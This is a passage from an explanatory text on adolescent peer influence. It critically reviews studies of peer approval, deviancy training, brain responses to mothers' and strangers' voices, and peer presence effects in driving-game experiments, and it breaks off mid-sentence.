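Random assignment removes selection because people don't choose their peers. The economists Michael Kremer and Dan Levy studied a large American university that assigned roommates by lottery. Men whose roommate had drunk alcohol before college got grades about a quarter of a point lower, on average, than men whose roommate hadn't. Women's grades didn't differ. So a roommate can affect a man's grades, but the reason may not be that he wants the roommate's approval, since a roommate who comes in drunk at night may also disturb his sleep.

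Adults also choose the groups in school programmes to prevent aggression. Boxer, Guerra and colleagues (2005) followed 285 third-graders in 46 such groups and 219 sixth-graders in 36 groups for a school year. Each child's aggression moved towards the average of the others in the group, so the most aggressive children became less aggressive and the least aggressive became more so. Some of this may be due to measurement error, which also makes extreme scores move towards the average.

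In experiments, researchers also control what the peers do. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025) pooled 79 reports with more than 9,500 participants and found an average effect of 0.47 on a scale much like d, though effects varied widely. Seeing peers do something changed behaviour more than getting their feedback or merely being with them. Feedback is the closest of the three to approval, so a good part of peer influence may be copying.

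*Determinants of Rule‐Breaking in Adolescence* gives an idea of how strongly adolescents can copy their peers. When most peers followed a rule, 17.6% of younger adolescents broke it, and when most peers broke it, 67.2% did. For older adolescents, the figures were 30.3% and 79.0%. Older adolescents broke the rule more often, but their peers' behaviour made about the same difference at both ages. A minority ignored what their peers did, including 28.0% of the younger group, who followed the rule either way.

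### Laughing at rule-breaking

Approval is easier to observe in conversation. Thomas Dishion and colleagues call it deviancy training when friends reward each other's talk of breaking rules. For *Deviancy training in male adolescent friendships* (1996), they filmed 186 boys aged 13 and 14, each talking with a friend. They coded whether the boys talked about rule-breaking or something ordinary, and whether the listener laughed or paused.

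Pairs of boys who reacted more positively to rule-breaking talk also did more of it. This fits the matching law, which holds that people divide their behaviour among options in proportion to the rewards each brings. If 60% of the laughs follow stories about shoplifting, about 60% of the stories should be about shoplifting. When both boys had been arrested before, rule-breaking talk and laughter each led to more of the other. When only one or neither had, laughter accompanied ordinary talk instead, so a boy with an arrest record apparently got laughs for rule-breaking talk only from a friend who had one too.

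Rule-breaking talk and laughter predicted increases in the boys' self-reported delinquency over the next two years, even after allowing for their earlier delinquency. Under the learning rule, each laugh raises what a boy expects from telling his next story, and he may eventually break more rules to have new stories to tell. But the boys had chosen their friends, and two boys who find theft funny might have become more delinquent without each other's laughter. Allowing for earlier delinquency also has the weakness that Sorjonen and colleagues describe. Laughter isn't always approval, either. A boy can enjoy a story about a stolen moped without thinking any better of the thief, and *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a review of research on positive emotion and antisocial behaviour, describes shared enjoyment as a way for friends to bond.

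If friends train each other in this way, treating delinquent teenagers in groups could make their behaviour worse. This seemed to happen in one of Dishion's own programmes, which offered group sessions to parents, to adolescents, or to both. A year later, teachers reported more problem behaviour among adolescents from the adolescent-only groups than among controls. Adolescents who had attended group sessions also reported more smoking, and still did after three years.

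Weiss, Caron and colleagues, in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, dispute that the groups did harm. Several of the effects were only marginally significant, breath tests showed no significant difference in smoking, and one of the control groups was not randomly assigned. Weiss and colleagues accept that deviancy training happens among friends, but they doubt that treatment adds much to it. Adolescents already spend about a third of their waking hours with peers, some 37 hours a week, so a one-hour session would add less than 3%, and with an adult in the room. Of their 18 new meta-analytic tests, 17 did not support the idea that groups do harm. The trade publication Youth Today reports that another meta-analysis, of nearly 375 studies, found no sign that treating antisocial young people in groups in the community increased delinquency.

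The make-up of the group may still matter. Ang and Hughes, in *Differential benefits of skills training with antisocial youth based on group composition*, pooled 38 studies of social skills training and found an overall benefit, with an effect size of 0.62, but a smaller benefit when every member of the group was antisocial. So the critics are probably right that group treatment seldom does harm on average, but filling a group with delinquents seems to make it less effective.

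### Popular and unpopular peers

The social pull formula gives each friend's approval a separate weight, w, and one experiment comes close to testing whether these weights differ. Cohen and Prinstein (2006), in *Peer Contagion of Aggression and Health Risk Behavior Among Adolescent Males*, recruited 43 White boys aged 16 and 17, all of average popularity at one American high school. Each boy believed he was in an internet chat room with three boys from his year, but a computer generated all three. Their profiles listed hobbies and named real pupils as their best friends. Depending on the condition, these pupils were either popular and well liked or unpopular and disliked.

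The boys said what they would do in various situations, such as if someone offered them a joint at a concert. They answered last, after seeing the other three choose something more aggressive or risky than most boys at the school would. The supposedly popular and unpopular boys gave the same answers, so any difference in how the boys responded came from who they thought was giving those answers.

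Boys in the high-status condition endorsed more aggression and risk (d = 0.73). When they logged off and answered again in private, the difference was nearly as large (d = 0.69). Later the group voted on whether to expel one member, who had admitted to things like enjoying time with his parents. Two of the fake boys voted to expel him, which left the participant with the deciding vote. In the high-status condition 86% voted him out, compared with 52% in the low-status condition.

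The private answers suggest that the boys weren't only trying to impress the others. But they had just answered the same questions in public and may have wanted to be consistent. They may also have thought popular boys knew better how to behave at a concert, which would be informational influence. The vote is better evidence that they wanted approval, because the others could see it and expelling someone brought no obvious benefit except the others' good opinion.

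Cohen and Prinstein's further conclusion, that boys actively distanced themselves from unpopular peers, is less convincing. They standardized the answers, which puts the average of all the boys near zero. If popular peers raised endorsement and unpopular peers had no effect, the low-status group would still score below zero and appear to have distanced itself. A third group that saw no answers from peers would have shown whether unpopular peers had an effect.

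Boys with more social anxiety conformed about as much to unpopular peers as to popular ones when answering in public. Perhaps they feared anyone's disapproval, so w was high for everybody. Status seems to matter in ordinary classrooms too. *Socialization of Physical and Social Aggression in Early Adolescents’ Peer Groups* followed 245 seventh-graders in 65 groups from autumn to spring, and reports that high-status members, rather than low-status ones, strongly influenced how aggressive the others were.

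### Mistaken beliefs about approval

The boys in the chat room conformed to people who didn't exist, and adolescents can also be wrong about what their real friends do or approve of. Ivaniushina and Titkova cite a review which found that teenagers' own drinking and smoking correlated much more strongly with what they thought their friends did than with what the friends reported. Some of this is projection, since a boy who drinks may assume that everyone does. But if people act on what they believe, their beliefs should also predict their behaviour better than the facts do.

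In the formula, a has to be the approval the person expects. Suppose the younger sister's four friends don't care either way about blue hair, so their true a is 0. If she thinks they love it and puts a at +2, their pull on her is 4 × 10 × 2 × 2 = +160, which outweighs her parents' −120. Each friend might dye her own hair for the same reason, and it would then look as if everyone had wanted blue hair.

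In a 1993 study at Princeton University, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students thought other students were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. Psychologists call this kind of misjudgement pluralistic ignorance. The students can't all have been right about the average student, though some may have understated their own comfort. Over a term, men's attitudes moved towards the norm they perceived, while women's did not. Cohen and Prinstein cite a further finding from this research, that students who didn't conform to the perceived norm came to feel more alienated. They suggest that telling adolescents what their peers really think may work better than trying to frighten them.

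### Counting likes

Online, adolescents have less need to guess whether their peers accept them. *Neural Reactivity to Social Reward Moderates the Association Between Social Media Use* points out that likes, followers and comments put a number on that acceptance. The number can mislead, because people who think a photo is stupid usually scroll past it, and a count of likes leaves out their disapproval.

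*The Developing Brain in the Digital Era* describes an experiment in which 34 adolescents aged 13 to 18 looked at 148 photos in an imitation of Instagram while lying in a brain scanner. Forty photos came from the participant's own account, 66 showed neutral things such as food or friends, and 42 showed risky or rude behaviour such as smoking. The researchers made up the number of likes on each photo, either 0 to 22 or 23 to 45, and said they came from earlier participants. Participants were more likely to like a photo if it seemed popular.

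This isolates the effect of the number of likes, but their meaning depends on the photo. Forty likes on a participant's own photo show approval of her, while 40 on a stranger's photo of a cigarette show what other teenagers approve of, which she could take as information about what is worth liking. Tapping a screen also takes no real effort or risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether she would smoke for 40 likes.

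### Helpful behaviour

Peers can also make adolescents more helpful. Choukas-Bradley, Giletta and colleagues (2015), in *Peer Influence, Peer Status, and Prosocial Behavior*, repeated the chat-room experiment with 304 boys and girls, about 12 or 13 years old. This time the fake classmates said they would volunteer to help others. Participants moved towards these answers in public, especially when the classmates had high status, and there was some evidence that the change lasted in private. In a similar experiment on alcohol, adolescents became less willing to drink, and popular peers who were against drinking seemed to have the most influence.

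For girls, the volunteering experiment also tested the effect of popularity separately from being liked. In public, girls who saw answers from popular but disliked classmates scored an average of 8.33 for willingness to help, compared with 7.76 for girls who saw similar answers from unpopular, disliked classmates. The difference (d ≈ 0.5) was borderline significant. If it is real, a girl can influence others without being much liked, and her approval may matter because it raises other girls' standing.

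These are stated intentions, and it is easier to say one would volunteer than to do it. They still suggest that wanting peers' approval isn't the same as wanting to get into trouble. In the formula, the same w multiplies a friend's approval of volunteering at a food bank and her approval of shoplifting.

### Parents and susceptibility

Parents can reduce friends' influence without changing how much the friends' approval counts. The older sister's friends have a w of 4 and contribute +160, while her parents have a w of 3 and contribute −120. If her parents' w rises to 5, they contribute −200, and her hair stays brown even though she cares as much about her friends as before. Her parents could also reduce n, the number of times she meets those friends, by supervising her more closely, or they could steer her towards friends who approve of other things.

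*The impact of parent–child interaction and adolescent deviant behavior* (2026) argues that adolescents with weak emotional bonds at home look to peers for support and identity, which puts them at greater risk of deviant behaviour. It cites earlier research in which having deviant friends partly accounted for the link between parent–adolescent relationships and adolescents' behaviour. Friendships may work similarly, since *Do Adolescents Adopt the Prosocial Behaviors of the Classmates They Like?* cites evidence that adolescents with few other chances of friendship are more easily influenced by the friends they have. An adolescent who can't count on approval at home may likewise find it harder to risk losing approval at school.

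*Associations Between Parenting Practices and Peer Pressure Among Adolescents* (2025) considers a different route, through autonomy and relatedness, which roughly mean feeling in charge of one's own life and close to others. On this view, a daughter who can disagree with her parents without losing their affection might expect the same of her friends. This is plausible, but most of the evidence on parents is correlational, and the cause may run the other way. For example, a 15-year-old who has started shoplifting with her friends is likely to get along worse with her parents.

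## How the brain's response to parents and peers changes

If friends' approval becomes more rewarding in adolescence, brain scans might show a stronger reward response to the same sign of approval. In the best-known scanning result, reward regions respond more from about age 13 or 14 to unfamiliar voices than to the mother's voice. But the unfamiliar voices belonged to other children's mothers, so the result is much weaker evidence about friends than it seems.

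### The social reorientation model

Eric Nelson and colleagues applied the idea of social reorientation to the brain in *The social re-orientation of adolescence* (2005). They sorted the brain processes behind social behaviour into three groups. Perceptual processes detect people, for example by their faces or voices. Affective processes attach emotional value to what we detect. They involve regions such as the ventral striatum and the amygdala, which responds to threats and other emotionally important things. Cognitive-regulatory processes, which depend on the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, help us understand other people and control how we respond.

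When a girl hears laughter behind her in a school corridor, the first group of processes picks out the voices, and the second makes them exciting or alarming. The third helps her consider whether anyone is laughing at her, and may stop her from turning round to check.

At puberty, the ovaries or testes start releasing much more sex hormone. Nelson and colleagues argue that this surge changes the affective processes, so the same laughter has a different emotional value at 13 than at 9. The prefrontal cortex matures more gradually, so controlled responses to that laughter take longer to develop. In the social pull formula, puberty would change w directly.

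Nelson, Jarcho and Guyer extended the model to other ages in *Social re-orientation and brain development* (2016). They describe phases of social life that centre in turn on the mother, play with peers, acceptance by a peer group, and romantic intimacy. In their revised model, each phase brings a strong motivation to engage with the people central to it, and that motivation weakens when the next phase begins. An adolescent should therefore respond more to people outside the family and less to her parents.

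The social reorientation model is hard to test. *Testing the adolescent social reorientation model during self and other evaluation* describes the usual approach, in which researchers compare a brain region's response to situations with and without peers. The tasks have involved faces, money and simulated driving, among other things. If adolescents stand out, the researchers call the result consistent with social reorientation. Such results make the model plausible but reveal little about how the shift works, and with so many regions and tasks to choose from, some result will nearly always fit.

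### Mothers' and strangers' voices

In *Neural circuits underlying mother's voice perception predict social communication abilities in children* (2016), Abrams, Chen and colleagues played children aged 7 to 12 nonsense words spoken by their mothers and by unfamiliar women. The mothers' voices produced more activity in hearing regions and in reward regions, including the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

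The same laboratory later added teenagers in *A Neurodevelopmental Shift in Reward Circuitry from Mother's to Nonfamilial Voices* (Abrams, Mistry and colleagues, 2022), which compared 24 children aged 7 to 12 with 22 adolescents aged 13 to 16. Each mother recorded sentences that began with her child's name and ended in a nonsense word such as "keebudieshawlt", using the tone she would use if her child asked about something in a museum. The researchers kept only the nonsense words, so that participants would respond to the voice rather than to meaning, and trimmed or stretched each one to just under a second.

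In the scanner, participants heard their own mother, two unfamiliar women saying the same words, and household noises such as a dishwasher. Their only task was to press a button when they heard a cat. In a test after the scan, they judged whether a voice was their mother's with 97.7% accuracy, and accuracy did not vary with age.

Both kinds of voice, compared with household noises, produced more activity in older participants than in younger ones in voice-selective regions and in regions that detect what deserves attention. The response to unfamiliar voices also rose with age in the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobe that helps to assign value. The response to the mother's voice showed no reliable change in either region. In a direct comparison, both regions responded more to the mother's voice in younger children and more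 to unfamiliar voices in older adolescents. The fitted lines cross at 13.8 years in the nucleus accumbens and 13.5 in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

The response to strangers' voices grew with age, but the response to the mother's voice didn't clearly weaken. Averaged over all ages, the mother's voice still produced the stronger response in many regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In several regions, older participants responded to it more strongly than younger ones did, although *The teen brain tunes in less to Mom's voice* (Digitale, 2022), an article from Stanford's medical school, tells parents that teenagers' brains no longer register their voices as they used to. The result supports only half of the revised model, because a growing response to strangers doesn't show that the motivation to engage with parents has weakened. It is also the opposite of the pattern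 in the questionnaires on support and the ratings of risk, where most of the change came from a decline on the adults' side.

The size of the change is hard to judge. Abrams and colleagues tested how well activity in each region predicted the ages of participants they had left out of the calculation. Predicted and actual ages correlated at least 0.34, and a correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in age. These correlations may be too high, because the team had picked the regions using all 46 participants, including those they later left out.

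The crossing age is also less exact than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the response to strangers minus the response to the mother equals 0.1 × (age − 13.8). If the two strangers' voices had been slightly more interesting, adding 0.1 at every age, the line would have crossed zero at 12.8 for the same participants. The study was also cross-sectional, so it didn't follow any child through the crossing.

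The bigger problem is that both strangers were mothers, no teenager spoke, and nobody expressed approval. The women also differed from the participant's own mother in being unfamiliar and in being outside the family, and either difference could explain the results. Abrams and colleagues acknowledge this and point to other evidence that adolescents' reward systems are especially sensitive to novelty. Adding a friend and an unknown teenager to the experiment would help separate these explanations. The table shows which responses should rise with age, compared with the response to one's own mother.

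| What adolescents become more responsive to | Another child's mother | A close friend | An unknown teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Other teenagers | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Anyone outside the family | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The experiment covered only the first of these columns. Its result can't come from an interest in other teenagers alone, but it fits the other two rows equally well. The most important omission is a friend's voice. *Personally valued voices engage reward-motivated behaviour and brain responses* mentions a proposal that familiar voices are rewarding when they belong to people who matter to us. If so, a best friend's voice might produce a stronger response than any stranger's.

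### Autistic adolescents

In 2026 the same group published a comparison of 39 autistic and 40 non-autistic people aged 7 to 17, matched for age, sex and IQ. *Brains of teens with autism 'tune in' less to unfamiliar voices* (Digitale, 2026) reports that participants again heard their mothers, two unfamiliar women and household noises. Reward and attention regions responded more strongly to voices in older non-autistic participants than in younger ones. The autistic participants did not show this increase with age, and some older ones had a weaker response than younger autistic children.

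The researchers also measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. Among older non-autistic participants, it was higher for unfamiliar voices than for the mother's. Among older autistic participants it was lower, especially in those with more severe difficulties in social communication. This recalls the autistic children who kept their mothers' foreign accents while their siblings picked up the local one.

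The research on autistic adolescents doesn't establish whether practice with new people makes the brain's response to new voices grow. If autistic adolescents talk to fewer people outside the family, a lack of practice may explain why their response doesn't grow as it does in others. But BBRF's *In Reversal of Typical Development Pattern in Adolescence* (2026), an account from a foundation that helped pay for the research, explains that the team didn't measure participants' social contact, so they couldn't tell a lack of experience from a difference in how the brain develops. The brain's response could also affect social contact, since a boy who finds new voices dull will probably start fewer conversations.

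Some of the difference exists before adolescence. *Impaired voice processing in reward and salience circuits predicts social communication* (Abrams, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2019) reported unusual processing of voices in autistic children, so a lack of teenage friendships can't be the whole cause. Earlier experience still could be. *Reward processing differences in autism* describes one account in which toddlers who pay less attention to people get fewer chances to learn from them, and the effects build up. Following the same children for years would help, and *Helping children with autism tune into voices* (Abrams, 2026) lists this as work still to do.

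The study is more informative about what the voice response measures. Abrams told Digitale that autistic teenagers "want to build friendships". If he is right, a teenager can want friends without responding more and more to strangers' voices, so the response is a poor measure of how much she wants her friends' approval.

A task closer to approval gave different results. In *Functional Connectivity During Social Reward Processing in Autistic and Neurotypical Adolescents*, 86 young people received positive responses from either a peer or a computer. A peer's response changed the connectivity between reward regions and regions involved in understanding people. This effect didn't differ between the autistic and non-autistic groups, though their connectivity differed in other ways. *Equifinal pathways and subtypes* also reports mixed evidence that autistic people find social rewards less motivating.

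### Faces, comfort and criticism

If social reorientation is a general change, it should appear in responses to faces too. Morningstar, Grannis, Nelson et al. (2019) tested this in *Associations Between Adolescents' Social Re-orientation Toward Peers Over Caregivers and Neural Response* with 40 people aged 8 to 19. Participants named the emotions in photographs of teenagers' faces. They also rated how close they were to their parents and their best friends on several scales, including one for approval.

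The researchers expected the faces to activate reward and emotion regions more in participants who were closer to friends than to parents. They found no such overall effect, nor any overall effect of age. Participants closer to friends instead showed less activity in parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which contributes to self-control. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that these participants restrained their responses to peers less. They may also have needed less effort to read the faces, if they spend more time looking at their friends. The experiment included no adult faces, so it's unclear whether any of these results are specific to peers.

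In the closeness ratings, participants with an average age of 13.9 still felt closer to their parents than to their friends, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The gap shrank by about 0.14 points a year across the sample, so on the fitted line friends would overtake parents at about 16 and a half, nearly three years later than the crossing for voices. The two estimates are rough and come from different groups of young people, but a teenager's reward regions may well respond more to a strange woman's voice than to her mother's while she still feels closer to her mother than to her best friend.

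Morningstar and colleagues also summarize two earlier experiments. In one, adolescents watched videos of emotional people, and brain regions including the ventral striatum and amygdala responded more to unfamiliar teenagers than to the adolescents' own parents. As with the voices, the teenagers were both new and outside the family. In the other, adolescents used a joystick to approach pictures of people. The nucleus accumbens and ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more active when they approached friends than when they approached less close peers or celebrities. Friends aren't new, so novelty can't be the only thing that activates these regions.

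*Probing the neural correlates of anticipated peer evaluation in adolescence* (2009), by Guyer, Nelson and colleagues, tested something closer to approval. Participants aged 9 to 17 looked at pictures of unfamiliar peers and judged how interested each one would be in chatting with them online. Older girls showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens than younger girls did when thinking about peers they wanted to chat with. Boys showed no such increase with age. This is roughly what we would expect if w for peers' approval grew, at least in girls. But the study didn't ask participants what their parents thought of them, so w for parents' approval might have grown as well.

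The comfort that parents provide declines more clearly. Morningstar and colleagues cite evidence that in children, but not in adolescents, a mother's presence reduces the release of cortisol, a stress hormone, and changes the amygdala's responses. A 15-year-old about to give a speech may get little physical relief from having her mother in the room, but she could still care a great deal about whether her mother thinks the speech is good.

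Young people's brains still respond to their mothers' opinions. For *Neural responses to maternal criticism in healthy youth* (2015), Lee, Siegle and colleagues played young people recordings of their own mothers criticizing them, praising them or saying something neutral. Criticism raised activity in emotional regions and lowered it in regions involved in self-control and in understanding other people. The recordings included no criticism from friends, so the experiment can't show whether a mother's disapproval hurts more than a friend's. *Developmental changes in the neural responses*, a study of responses to mothers' smiling faces, adds that a worsening relationship with the mother during puberty can raise the risk of later emotional and behavioural problems.

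### Parents' and peers' opinions in one task

Most of these experiments leave out either parents or peers. *Neural mechanisms of social influence in adolescence* (Welborn, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016) included both. Its participants were 19 Mexican-American high-school students aged 16 to 18, who had rated works of art from 0 to 100 several weeks earlier. One parent of each student and 40 pupils at the same school had also rated the art, so the researchers could use real opinions instead of invented ones.

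In the scanner, students saw a message such as "Your Peer's rating was 75", then the picture, and rated it again. The researchers had chosen pictures on which the parent or at least one peer disagreed with the student by 20 points or more. On average, students moved their ratings 22.5 points towards their parents' and 12.8 points towards their peers'. All 19 students moved reliably towards their parents' ratings, and 13 moved reliably towards their peers'.

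Parents' and peers' opinions both produced more activity than no opinion in much the same regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and regions that people use to think about what others think. Only the visual cortex responded more to parents' opinions than to peers', and no region responded more to peers'. These students were well past the age at which the response to strangers' voices overtook the response to the mother's voice. If that change reflected a general preference for people outside the family, we might expect these students to show a stronger response to peers' opinions.

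The parent was someone the student had known all her life, while the peer was an unnamed pupil from the same school. The students may also have thought that their parents knew more about art, which would be informational influence. For these reasons, it would be a mistake to conclude that parents' approval counts almost twice as much as peers' at 17.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers picked the pictures. Suppose a girl in a good mood first gave a painting 80, though she would normally give it 60. If her parent gave it 55, the gap was large enough for the painting to qualify, and her second rating would probably fall towards her parent's rating even if she ignored it. Among 40 peers, somebody would disagree with her by 20 points about almost any picture, so fewer peer pictures needed an unusual first rating to qualify. This drift was therefore probably larger for the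 parent pictures.

The scans covered only 19 students, so they could also have missed a moderate difference between parents and peers. Students with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex moved further towards their peers, with a correlation of 0.50. But with so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.78, so the true link could be anywhere from negligible to very strong.

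In a task of this kind, Do, McCormick and Telzer (2020) found that early adolescents often kept their own opinions when their parents or peers disagreed. They were more likely to conform when parents and peers favoured more positive behaviour. Kwon, Do and colleagues (2020) describe the wider research as mixed, with peers' influence outweighing parents' in some studies and parents' influence outweighing or buffering peers' in others.

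### Puberty, learning and leaving home

The Stanford researchers treat the change in response to voices as biological. Vinod Menon, the senior researcher, told Digitale that teenagers who seem not to listen to their parents "are wired to pay more attention to voices outside their home". The scans show only that the response differs with age. Hormones could cause this difference, but so could several years of meeting new people.

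The best evidence that hormones can make a social signal rewarding comes from *Dopamine mediates testosterone-induced social reward in male Syrian hamsters* (Bell and Sisk, 2013). Adult male hamsters come to prefer a place where they have encountered the scent of females, but males before puberty don't. Young males given testosterone learned the preference too, unless they also received a drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. The young males had no sexual experience, so they hadn't learned from earlier encounters that the scent led to anything good.

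This shows that the mechanism Nelson and colleagues proposed can work, at least for a signal of a possible mate. A friend's good opinion of one's hair is much less specific, and no single scent or sound marks it. The human evidence is also thin. Girls usually start puberty earlier than boys, so if sex hormones drive the response to voices, it should probably shift earlier in girls. Abrams and colleagues found similar changes with age in both sexes, but with 17 girls and 29 boys they could easily have missed a difference of a year or so. They also analysed participants' age, not their stage of puberty. In the ratings of helpful and harmful acts, boys further along in puberty were less easily influenced than other boys their age, which we wouldn't expect if hormones simply made peers matter more.

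Learning could produce a similar shift without hormones. A child who starts secondary school meets dozens of new people, and some of them turn out to be fun. Each time one does, by the learning rule, she should expect slightly more reward from the next new voice. An adolescent who rarely met anyone new would show a smaller change, as the autistic participants did, though their smaller change could also have other causes.

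A simpler version of the learning explanation, that children get bored with their mother's voice, fits the evidence badly. A 7-year-old has already heard that voice for years, so most of the boredom should have set in by then. The change with age was also in the response to strangers.

In rodent experiments, researchers can control whether an animal lives with others. *Long-Term Impacts of Post-weaning Social Isolation on Nucleus Accumbens Function* describes a reorganization of social life in adolescent rodents that resembles the one in humans, and reports that disrupting it may lead to maladaptive behaviour in adulthood. If so, rodents need company at this age to develop normally, but this wouldn't show that company starts the reorganization, because an animal's biology may determine when it needs peers.

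Nardou and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, tested how learning from company changes with age in mice. They kept mice with companions on one kind of bedding and then alone on another, and later let them choose between the two. A mouse that prefers the first bedding has learned to associate it with company. This preference was strongest at about six weeks of age, in adolescence, and had disappeared in mature adults. Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal within the brain, caused a lasting change in connections in the nucleus accumbens of young mice but not of adults. A single dose of the drug MDMA restored both this effect and the learning in adults.

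Age determined how readily these mice learned from company, but they needed company to learn anything, so neither a fixed timetable nor learning alone explains the result. The result is limited as a model of human adolescence because the mice lived with others of their own age, so it doesn't show whether peers gained value relative to mothers. The learning also peaked and then declined, whereas Abrams and colleagues scanned nobody over 16 and so couldn't have seen a decline. The finding that mice drink more alcohol in company concerns the separate question of how an audience affects behaviour.

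This timetable may have evolved because an animal that stays with its parents risks mating with relatives, and because it needs partners and allies of its own. Morningstar and colleagues describe a shift from caregivers to peers at puberty across cultures and species, so schools or phones are unlikely to have caused it. This explanation is compatible with either mechanism, since evolution could have produced the shift through sex hormones, a period of rapid learning, or both.

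This explanation can accommodate almost any result. A preference for strangers would help an adolescent find a mate, a preference for friends would help her keep allies, and continued respect for parents would keep her fed. Sex differences should be more revealing, because in many mammals one sex leaves home more often than the other. *Long-Term Impacts of Post-weaning Social Isolation on Nucleus Accumbens Function* reports that male rodents are more sensitive than females to social reward. But the growing response to anticipated peer evaluation appeared only in girls, and the response to voices changed similarly in both sexes. The explanation also makes it odd that the voices of other children's mothers become so rewarding, since those women are unlikely mates and not obviously useful allies.

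The most likely explanation is that puberty, or brain maturation at about the same time, makes some kinds of company more rewarding and easier to learn from, while experience determines whose company that is. Most of the supporting evidence comes from hamsters and mice. Researchers could test this in people by comparing adolescents of the same age at different stages of puberty. They could also compare pupils who change school with all their old classmates and pupils who arrive knowing nobody. Scanning each pupil's brain before and after the move, while a parent and a friend each praise something the pupil has done, would finally measure the response to approval itself.

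## Peer presence and adolescent risk-taking

Friends may change an adolescent's choices just by watching or being nearby, even if they don't praise anything. This is called a peer presence effect. Psychologists have looked for it mainly in video driving games, where teenagers seem to drive more recklessly in front of friends. The effect appears in some conditions, but it is smaller and less consistent than the early experiments suggested.

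### The driving games

Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, tested 306 people aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, or 24 and over. They randomly assigned each person to play a driving game alone or with two people of the same age in the room. The youngest group scored about twice as high for risky driving with peers as alone, and the middle group about 50% higher. Peers made little difference to the oldest group. But the peers could talk freely, so some may simply have told the driver to go faster.

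Chein, Albert and colleagues (2011), in *Peers increase adolescent risk taking*, removed most of that pressure and scanned players' brains. In their Stoplight game, the player drives down a straight track with 20 intersections. Just before each one, the light turns yellow, and the player either brakes and waits briefly or keeps going. Running the light causes no delay if the way is clear, but a crash causes a longer delay than braking. Players earn money for finishing quickly, and they can't tell which lights are safe to run.

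Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019) copied the game's settings for a Dutch version and listed them in *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making only Present in Males?* Waiting at a red light takes 3 seconds, a crash delays the driver by 6, and in the scored rounds half of all attempts to run a light end in a crash. Running a light therefore loses 0.5 × 6 = 3 seconds on average, about the same as waiting. A teenager who runs more lights is showing a preference for a gamble over a certain delay, not playing badly.

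Chein and colleagues scanned 14 adolescents (aged 14 to 18), 14 young adults (19 to 22) and 12 adults (24 to 29), each of whom brought two friends of the same sex and about the same age. Each participant played two rounds alone and two while the friends, to the participant's surprise, watched on a monitor next door. The friends told the player over an intercom that they could see the game and had predicted how it would go. The researchers had asked the friends not to encourage any particular way of playing.

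Only the adolescents ran significantly more lights and crashed more often when their friends were watching. Jezebel's *Friends Make Teenagers Do Dumb Things* puts the increases at 40% for lights and 60% for crashes. The statistical evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. For lights run, p was 0.025 in a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. The more usual two-tailed test would double that to 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. A direct test of whether friends affected the three age groups differently did not reach that threshold (p = 0.084).

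The scans showed a clearer difference between ages. When the light turned yellow, adolescents had more activity in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex (an area above the eyes that helps to value rewards) if their friends were watching than when they played alone. The older groups showed no such increase. When adolescents played alone, these regions responded no more strongly than adults' did. Thirty participants had filled in Steinberg and Monahan's questionnaire on resistance to peers. Those who called themselves less resistant had a larger increase in the ventral striatum when friends watched (r = −0.54, 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to −0.75).

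Some of the extra activity could be a result of the extra risk-taking rather than its cause. Both regions were more active when the adolescents ran a light than when they braked, and the adolescents ran more lights in front of friends. The comparison between rounds didn't separate the two kinds of decision.

### The dual systems model

Chein and colleagues interpret their results with the dual systems model, which *Expanding understanding of adolescent neural sensitivity to peers* describes as a mismatch in timing between two brain systems. The reward system, which includes the ventral striatum, develops early. The cognitive control system, which includes the lateral prefrontal cortex, keeps maturing until at least the mid-20s. In the years between, a teenager is strongly drawn to rewards and not yet very good at resisting them.

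The social version of the model adds that being with peers is itself rewarding at this age. Their company makes the reward system respond more strongly to other rewards, such as getting through a yellow light. On this account, the driver can be drawn to take the risk without thinking that anyone will admire her for it.

The results fit the reward half of this model better than the control half. Adults had more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex than adolescents did, with or without an audience, but the two groups took about the same number of risks when alone. If adults were using that activity to restrain themselves, it had no visible effect on their driving. The choice of game may explain this. People who said they were keen on new sensations ran more lights, but people who said they were impulsive did not, which suggests that the game depends little on self-control. That makes it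 a poor test of whether friends weaken self-control, so the finding that friends affected reward regions and not control regions may partly reflect the task.

Real-life recklessness also supports the model less directly than it seems to. Defoe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of laboratory tasks in which 11- to 13-year-olds took more risks than 14- to 19-year-olds. Outside the laboratory, older teenagers take more risks. Defoe and colleagues think this is simply because they have more opportunities. For example, a 12-year-old may have a strong taste for speed and no self-control, but no car to drive.

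### What an audience adds

Friends in the next room could affect a driver's choices in at least three ways. They could make any reward feel larger, which would raise V in Ciranka and van den Bos's formula, p × V^ρ + ψ. They could make her hope for their approval, which would change the social term ψ. That term can be positive or negative, depending on what the friends like. They could also distract her, which would make her choices more erratic without changing V or ψ.

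| If watching peers... | With friends who favour caution | Choosing between money now and more money later |
|---|---|---|
| Make every reward feel larger | She still takes more risks | She takes the money now more often |
| Add the hope of approval | She takes fewer risks | It depends on what she thinks they admire |
| Distract her | No consistent change | Her choices become inconsistent |

The last column describes an experiment by Weigard, Chein and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Anonymous Peer Observation on Adolescents' Preference for Immediate Rewards*. They told half of 64 students, aged 18 to 22, that another student of the same sex and similar age was watching by closed-circuit link. The supposed observer was a recording of a student's introduction, and participants replied with their name, age, year of study, subject, and favourite film and colour. All 64 students then made repeated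 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum today and $1,000 later, until the researchers found the immediate sum each student valued as much as the delayed $1,000.

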